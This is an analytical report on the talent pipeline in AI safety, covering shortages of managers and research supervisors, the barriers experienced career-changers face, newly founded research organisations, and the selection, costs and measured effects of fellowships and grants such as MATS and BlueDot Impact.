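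When an organisation can't find a manager, a researcher may take the job out of a sense of duty. The vacancy then no longer appears in the statistics, but the researcher has less time for research and may manage poorly. Even a good manager may struggle without proper records. One organisation had not documented its decisions in six years, so an employee had to reconstruct them by questioning one former staff member after another.

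*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the shortage of managers is partly due to weak rewards. In most companies, promotion to management brings more money and status. In AI safety, people often admire researchers more than managers, and a manager takes on extra risk and responsibility for little in return. The article gives no figures on pay or status to support this. If this explanation is right, raising managers' salaries would attract fewer good managers than raising their salaries and giving them more authority.

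### Experienced people who tried to enter

Experienced people from other professions can find it complicated to move into AI safety, even though the shortage of managers should make employers compete for them. Of the 18 career-changers interviewed in 2026, who had worked for an average of 15 years, 13 called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, and then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

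Many of them felt that the field was closed to outsiders. One said that "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". The interviewers also spoke to seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment, and five of these described questions about candidates' values that mostly tested familiarity with the community. Such questions favour people who have attended the right events and programmes and learned the right vocabulary, so a senior civil servant who cares a great deal about AI risk can still do badly on them.

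Requirements were often unclear. Nine candidates didn't know which achievements employers valued. A product specialist with ten years' experience was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could explain what kind of project would count. Several candidates had trouble with job titles that other industries don't use, or with advertisements that combined several jobs. Rejected applicants seldom learned why, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time.

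Seven of the 18 eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five worked on independent projects instead, such as consultancies or paid services. These may prove useful, but they don't help an existing organisation that needs a manager.

There is less evidence of age bias. In an online discussion of career changes, one participant said that young people in effective altruism often assume older people are closed-minded and difficult to work with. Someone who had just turned 50 replied that their experience was different. They had to learn how their younger colleagues communicated, but found them open to new ideas. A public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. This prejudice is about a profession, but it mainly affects people old enough to have had long government careers.

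Hiring practices can also exclude older applicants even when employers have no prejudice against them. If employers treat a fellowship as the main proof of commitment, they favour people who can leave their jobs for three months, which is usually easier for a 24-year-old graduate than for a 45-year-old with a mortgage and two children. Researchers could test for direct bias by sending employers applications that differ only in the candidate's apparent age, but nobody appears to have tried this in AI safety.

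### What employers reply

Employers say they receive far more applications than they can examine properly. One organisation received 670 for one post. Some applicants now use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job advertisement that they can't talk about the listed experience when a recruiter calls. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters therefore have some reason to distrust CVs and to ask for long tests.

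A lack of good applicants can't explain every vacancy, however. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance. Some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. This is understandable in a small team, where one bad manager can do a lot of damage. But in the invented example, leaving a supervisor's post empty for eight months also removes three junior places for that time.

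Employers and career-changers also disagree about how much commitment and knowledge newcomers need. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that a week of reading and a weekend workshop would give experienced professionals a reasonable grounding in AI safety. A reader objected that some obstacles may be useful because they select people who really care about the problem. The reader then partly retracted this, since family obligations can stop committed people too, but also thought outsiders can quickly learn a shallow version of the field's views and need much longer to learn to reason from them.

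*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a grantmaker's reasons for hiring young people. Senior safety researchers usually give up too much valuable work if they become grantmakers, and experienced outsiders are not always good hires. Initiative and commitment don't depend on age, so it can be better to hire a young person who has both and give them time to learn. The grantmaker also started young, which may have made this argument more appealing.

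These replies are most convincing for jobs that involve decisions about research or strategy, and less so for accounting or recruitment, where an experienced outsider can do much of the work from the start. The career-changers' complaints are also compatible with a shortage of research supervisors, since probably few of the 18 could direct a technical experiment.

Organisations could also approach the people they need instead of waiting for applications. The organisers of an event called Praxis used tournament results to pick successful competitive debaters, invited them to two days of talks and discussions on AI safety, and then helped those who were interested find a way into the field. One reader worried that brilliant debaters might persuade everyone to pursue the wrong strategy. The same method might work better for recruiting research supervisors, because a professor's publications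 and former students are more direct evidence of the ability employers want.

### Three organisations led by senior researchers

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it was encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries. A large grant can bring a senior researcher into AI safety or move one from another safety job. Only a researcher who is new to the field adds to its number of supervisors, though a move may still be worthwhile if the researcher achieves more in the new job.

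Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, came to AI safety late in his career. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he began to warn publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and turned his research towards them. In June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. LawZero is trying to build AI that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own.

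Bengio entered the field two years before this funding, so the money wasn't his reason for doing so, but it did allow him to employ a team outside his university. LawZero's effect on the supply of supervisors depends on how many of its other senior staff were machine-learning researchers new to safety, since hiring a research lead from another safety nonprofit leaves a gap there.

Resolution is a clearer case of senior people moving within the field. The seven founders it named at its 2026 launch came from the alignment team of the British AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution's money therefore drew none of them into AI safety. Even Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment, was already head of research at Timaeus.

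Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the grant depends on a combination of hiring success and need for computing power. Resolution may therefore not receive roughly a third of the money if it can't find enough suitable people or use enough computing power. It wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the equity that frontier labs offer. If low pay has kept experienced people away, Resolution should be able to recruit some from universities and industry as well as from other safety groups.

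Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage by competing with other new organisations for the same experienced researchers. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. This makes sense for an organisation that wants quick results and expects AI to do much of the work, but it leaves others to train new supervisors. In the invented example, moving ten supervisors to an organisation that takes no juniors would remove 30 of the 300 places, even though all ten would still be doing safety research.

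There are also benefits. Irving and his colleagues think that researchers with different theories will make faster progress in one organisation than if they exchange ideas every six months. These researchers' departures may also let deputies at their old organisations take on more responsibility and learn to lead. Resolution intends to use a small part of its grant to fund research elsewhere, and has asked for ideas on creating posts for younger researchers. These benefits would be greatest if the vacated jobs went to people who were ready to lead but had not had the chance.

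Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is more clearly a new senior entrant. In July 2026, at 38, he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He had already co-written a 2025 paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. According to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, he had also stopped supervising graduate students whose work was unrelated to AI.

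The profile attributes Tsimerman's move to the importance of the problem, not the pay. This is hard to verify because frontier labs pay very well, but he began changing subjects before he took the job. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reports that he told the Toronto Star the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine-learning lab. According to Globes, he took leave from the university instead of resigning, so he could enter the field without giving up a permanent post. In theory, such protection makes it easier for established people to move.

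In September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. His co-founder, Andrew Critch, came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and had worked on AI safety for years. Coefficient Giving's first $10 million therefore brought together a newcomer and an established safety researcher. The money may have changed what Tsimerman could do in the field, though it didn't draw him into it. At OpenAI he would have been one more senior researcher, whereas an institute can recruit others.

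It plans to employ dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (2026), an interview in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that up to 30 mathematics professors and other faculty members will spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area with AI researchers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026) reports that Tsimerman said after winning the medal that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety.

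The visitors know how to choose a mathematical problem and supervise a doctorate, but they will still have much to learn because most safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Their experience should be most useful in theoretical work, such as establishing what a neural network has learned. The institute will teach them existing theories through seminars and working groups, much as a mathematics department would, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). When speed matters, it will also publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review. That could help the research but make it harder for younger faculty to get credit for it at their home universities.

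A semester's visit is also much easier to arrange than a change of career. Professors can keep their jobs, salaries and students, which they may be reluctant to give up to join a safety organisation. But the programme will add lasting capacity only if some of them keep working on safety afterwards. If ten of the 30 did, and each supervised three doctoral students on safety, the field would gain 30 places for junior researchers without taking a supervisor from any existing group. The first research semester begins in January 2027.

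## Programme records: what courses and fellowships have produced

AI safety programmes have mostly trained students, recent graduates and programmers, and rarely professors. They have grown from a few workshops a year to fellowships with thousands of applicants, and most alumni who answer surveys work on safety. It is much harder to tell how many would have done so without the programmes.

### From workshops to fellowships

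From about 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute invited small groups of mathematicians and programmers to workshops on its theoretical problems. The workshops suited people who could already follow a proof. AI Safety Camp, which first met on Gran Canaria in 2018, added a research project, in which newcomers formed teams, chose a question and worked on it with some help from a mentor.

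Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, thought it drew in bystanders by showing them that they could do something about the problem. But he said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that teams often chose poor projects and that mentors with little interest in those projects seldom came back, so the camp asked mentors to propose the projects instead. JJ Hepburn, who advised people trying to enter the field, warned against judging anyone by their results at the camp, since the only good researcher in a team might be stuck with a hopeless project.

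AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that organisers in Cambridge ran as a series of group discussions, opened the field to people who weren't ready for research. It explained why AI might be dangerous and introduced the main lines of research, but it didn't teach machine learning or try to get people jobs. BlueDot Impact grew out of the course in 2022. Discussion leaders need to know the reading but don't have to be established researchers, so a course can expand much faster than a programme that depends on mentors.

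Other newcomers needed engineering skills. Redwood Research ran a bootcamp to train strong Python programmers as machine-learning engineers. Its head, Buck Shlegeris, expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer for every researcher. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, now teaches similar skills in four to five weeks to people who know some programming and mathematics.

MATS began with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, who wanted to supervise more people than he could manage alone. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative handled the interviews and logistics, and 14 people from the reading course joined. They spent a few months on shared readings, expanded on an existing piece of research and then tried an open problem. Hubinger talked to each of them for half an hour a week. For the second stage, he halved the group and extended the calls to an hour, so they still took him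 about seven hours a week.

Policy fellowships developed alongside the technical ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain offers three-month fellowships in policy research. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in American government offices and think tanks, where they gain the direct experience that policy employers value.

Frontier labs started their own fellowships late. Anthropic took its first safety fellows in 2025. It gives them mentors from its staff, a computing budget and a chance to show their work to a possible employer.

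### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is the largest research fellowship in the field. By August 2026 it had supported more than 630 researchers, according to MATS (2026), and that autumn it went from two cohorts a year to three. It has become much harder to get into. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted a third of applicants. In early 2024 its co-director, Kidd, put the rate at about 15 per cent. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers, one for every 18 completed applications.

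The table comes from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), one of a series of unsigned analyses of the selection process.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's degree | Doctoral level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 8% |

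Applicants were becoming better qualified until winter 2026. The sudden fall in the doctoral share in summer 2026 is probably due to missing data, because the education levels for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, while those for earlier cohorts add up to nearly 100. The new application form may not have recorded many applicants' degrees.

For that cohort, MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of having each mentor's group review them separately. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against a set of criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35 per cent, and soft skills 15 per cent. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

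Applications were a poor guide to how well fellows would do. According to MATS (2026), a timed coding test predicted who got in, but in three cohorts it had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the information in the applications combined accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in those ratings in winter 2024–25, 34 per cent in summer 2025 and 26 per cent in winter 2026.

This suggests that MATS can't reliably tell the last applicants it accepts from the first it rejects. The coding test could still be good at keeping out people who can't program. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and among people who can all program well, small differences in programming skill may hardly matter.

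### Mentors, money and time

MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. Many people are therefore willing to mentor for a few months, even though employers can't find enough people who can lead research full-time.

The main MATS programme usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). Technical fellows can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

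The stipend may matter less than the computing budget. In a survey of early alumni, MATS found that 30 per cent would have come without a stipend. It had already cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 after hearing similar comments. A winter 2026 fellow wrote in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that they had expected to pay for the same experiments out of an ordinary salary, but changed their mind during the programme. At the time, MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, and this fellow's two-person team asked for another $3,000.

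Fellows who do well can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has accepted about 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts. The extension partly addresses employers' complaint that three months is too short to judge someone. MATS reported that three-quarters of the 36 fellows in its four-month 2024 extension published their results in some form, and that 57 per cent of those who published had work accepted by a conference.

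### Where MATS graduates work

MATS's last full alumni report appeared in October 2024 and covered its first four programmes. Of the 72 people who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment (49 per cent as employees or interns and 29 per cent independently) and only one person was working on capabilities.

The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni MATS had contacted, and about 85 others didn't reply. The true share working on alignment would be 36 per cent if none of those 85 did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. It is probably closer to 78 per cent than to either extreme, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

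The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS (2026) breaks down the results for 106 of them by cohort. Across these cohorts, 64 per cent had published something since joining MATS, 33 per cent had a paper at a leading conference and 46 per cent had received funding. These figures understate what alumni eventually achieve, because 33 of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort and had only just finished the programme or were still in it. Without them, 77 per cent had published and 40 per cent had a paper at a leading conference.

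The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. By the same calculation, 95 per cent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab. Most respondents would have to count as both, as someone on Google DeepMind's safety team could. In an announcement from around the same time, MATS listed more than 200 alumni across three frontier labs, the British AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits. The survey may have counted past or informal connections as employment. Its written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more.

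MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded active safety start-ups. Both figures exclude the much larger cohorts that finished later.

### How other programmes compare

A 2025 analysis used the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships to identify those who had also taken part in another fellowship. The table shows four of the nine and the total.

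| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA, in Cambridge, seems to prepare people for other programmes, while few people need another fellowship after MATS. Talos, which trains people for European AI policy, sends nearly a fifth of its participants on to another fellowship. Two fellowships in a row may be useful to somebody changing careers, who may need six months of supervised work. More surprisingly, few fellows had done another fellowship first, so most people evidently don't follow the standard route step by step.

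The compiler also estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The estimate was quick and relied on AI tools and personal judgement. This share matters to anyone who worries that safety programmes train people for capabilities research, and the programmes could easily publish better figures.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that 40 per cent of its first group of fellows had since joined the company full-time and 80 per cent had published their work as a paper. It has advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week, about two and a half times what MATS offers for winter 2027, although MATS also covers housing and meals. A lab partly controls its own placement rate because it decides how many fellows to hire. A high rate may show that the fellowship works well as a long job interview, which would help the lab avoid bad hires but might add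 few researchers to the field.

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research, which estimated in 2024 that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The cost was roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each of them. The percentage is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent at MATS, because MATS counts all participants who now work in the field, whereas Arb tried to count only those who were there because of the camp.

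### Why placement rates don't measure an effect

A programme that accepts one applicant in 18 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. People who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and many of those it accepts have done research before. Without MATS, some would have gone straight into a job, joined another fellowship or worked alone on a grant. The effect of a fellowship is the difference between what its alumni do and what they would have done without it.

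The size of that difference determines what a new researcher costs:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share who work in safety − share who would have anyway).

Kidd gave the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 as $40,800. If 80 per cent of fellows end up in safety and none would have done so without MATS, each additional safety researcher costs $51,000. At the same placement rate, the cost rises to $204,000 if 60 per cent of all fellows would have entered safety anyway, and to $816,000 if 75 per cent would have.

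In reply to Arb's evaluation, Kidd explained that MATS mainly speeds up people who are already on their way into AI safety research. Bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed out is a lower priority, and MATS doesn't claim that most of its fellows are such people. Kidd argued that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that newcomers often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. It makes sense to give mentors' scarce time to the people most likely to use it.

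Some alumni describe the benefit in the same way. One told MATS that the programme had brought a result forward by more than six months and somewhat improved its quality. If each fellow in a cohort of 100 started their career six months earlier, the field would gain 50 years of research for about $4.1 million, or $82,000 per year of research, not counting salaries. That would be a reasonable price, but the estimate depends on the fellows' own guesses about what would have happened without the programme.

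Another difficulty is that part of a fellowship's value comes from its reputation. Asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Greater skill makes fellows better researchers, and a stronger CV or a reference also helps employers find good candidates. But if there is only one vacancy, the CV or reference may only decide which of two good candidates gets it. A programme could then greatly help its own fellows while adding few people to the field.

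The case for MATS is stronger when its alumni create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His statement appears in a fundraising appeal, and he can't know what he would have done otherwise. Still, if even a few such claims are true, founders could account for more of the programme's effect than all the alumni who took existing jobs.

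### Rejected applicants as a comparison

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published the obvious check, a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it rejected. Yale EA, a student group that ran an introductory fellowship on effective altruism, considered one. After two years, it had found no relationship between its interview scores and how involved participants later became. But it thought measuring the rejected applicants would make little sense, because rejection itself may put people off. It eventually admitted everyone it interviewed.

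MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Many rejected applicants keep trying, which suggests that some would enter the field without a fellowship. Reapplications also complicate comparisons between fellows and rejected applicants, since someone rejected in 2025 may be a fellow in 2026. An analyst would have to group people by the result of their first application and follow all of them, including those who later got in.

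A simple comparison would in any case overstate the programme's effect, because the programme rejects weaker applicants. Economists often avoid this problem by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off score, who should be nearly identical. MATS used such a cut-off to decide which 600 or so applicants could apply to mentors, but it would be of little use for this comparison. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026), mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants for experimental research who had passed in the usual way. Someone just above the cut-off therefore had almost no better chance of a place than someone just below it.

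The waiting list is more promising, because the roughly 63 people MATS put on it in summer 2026 must have been close in quality to the last people who received offers. MATS could choose at random among applicants whom mentors consider equally good, then use public sources to look up everyone's job and publications two or three years later, so that the result wouldn't depend on who answers a survey.

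One cohort would be too small for this comparison. With 60 people in each group, and about 60 per cent of them working in safety, the margin of error on the difference would be around 17 percentage points, so an increase from 55 to 65 per cent probably couldn't be distinguished from chance. With 300 in each group, the margin would fall to about 8 points. MATS could reach that number in under two years by running three cohorts a year. It would lose little by drawing lots, because its applications predict very little about how well fellows do.

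Even this test would miss some effects. If a fellow takes a job that someone on the waiting list would have filled, the trial shows a gain although the field has gained nobody. If a fellow founds an organisation that hires three people from the waiting list, the trial understates the gain.

### Grants to individuals

People can also change careers without joining a programme. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had awarded 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million (about $3,000 each on average) and 95 career transition grants worth $5.7 million (about $59,000 each), according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Both totals grew quickly that autumn. In 17 days, BlueDot made nine more transition grants, averaging $79,000 each.

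BlueDot Impact's rapid grants of up to $20,000 can pay for a small project, an event or travel. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Its transition grants range from about $20,000 to $200,000 and go to people who work full-time on changing careers. According to *Career Transition Grants*, recipients must send weekly updates and a final report, and must return any remaining money if they find a full-time job before the grant ends.

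From May 2026 BlueDot also helped assess applications to Coefficient Giving's older programme for career changers, and BlueDot took over the programme in September. The average transition grant is $59,000, almost 50% more than the cost of an additional place at MATS. A grant can support someone for longer, but it comes with an adviser and introductions rather than a mentor with a research project.

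Transition grants have the same selection effect as fellowships. BlueDot looks for "evidence that you are already moving", such as recent research or policy work. This helps it avoid funding people who will never make the transition, but favours those who might make it without a grant. But it also asks applicants what the money would change, for example whether they could start sooner or attempt something more ambitious. The grants only began in May 2026, so it is too early to know how many recipients will stay in the field. If BlueDot kept in touch with rejected applicants, it could compare them with recipients, a comparison the fellowships lack.

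BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, because it thinks most people have more direct ways into the field. The Future of Life Institute took no applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme. A doctorate is slow, but the vast majority of research leads have one. Paying mostly for quick transitions may bring in more contributors by 2028 but leave fewer people ready to lead in the 2030s, unless companies and nonprofits learn to train leads themselves.

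### Experienced people and founders

Critics complain that these programmes mainly serve young people who want to do research. A 2025 count found more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Future managers and campaigners therefore have few ways to show commitment, and some compete for research places instead. Those who win a place may then go into policy or management, where they use their second-best skills.

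The critic who made the count imagined two candidates for a senior management post. One had done MATS and risen from researcher to research manager, and the other had a business degree and years of experience managing people at technology companies. The critic thought employers would unfairly prefer the MATS graduate. An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the MATS graduate, because they had taught technical people to manage before but could not teach an outside manager enough to decide which research mattered. A former civil servant agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an organisation linked to effective altruism, and every student dropped out.

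The reply doesn't explain why there are so few programmes for experienced scientists, who already have technical training, even for posts that involve directing research. In winter 2023–24, 48 per cent of MATS fellows were still studying for a degree, and MATS reported that only 10 per cent had completed a doctorate.

MATS says it welcomes people at every career stage, including policy professionals and technical researchers who are new to machine learning. MATS (2026) announced a track for founders and field-builders, which started in September 2026 alongside the research tracks. The track is for entrepreneurial generalists who want to launch new safety projects.

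MATS has also created a Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own ambitious agendas. Kidd described it as a programme for senior researchers when he first raised money for it. It could help people who have the ideas and experience to lead a group but lack an institution to do it in. The first application round closed on 31 October 2026, and the first Residents are due to start in early 2027.

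BlueDot's Incubator Week is much shorter, lasting five days in San Francisco. Founders can receive up to $200,000 if BlueDot likes their plan. The 50 people in earlier groups have raised more than $10 million from other funders, an average of more than $200,000 each, though a few large investments could account for most of it. Halcyon Futures says it has supported 200 people changing careers.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, starts roughly where BlueDot's grants stop. An early idea can receive up to $2 million, a young organisation up to $20 million, and one that is ready to expand can receive more. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of organisations it would like to exist, but founders can also propose their own. There is no deadline, and software rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that seem to be written by a chatbot.

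Fellowships aim to produce a few founders after several years, while Tailwind looks for people who are ready now. Coefficient Giving sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job. It hopes to attract lab staff, and someone from a capabilities team would add a new supervisor to the field. A research lead from a safety team would not, but the new organisation might open places for juniors that the lab would never have offered.
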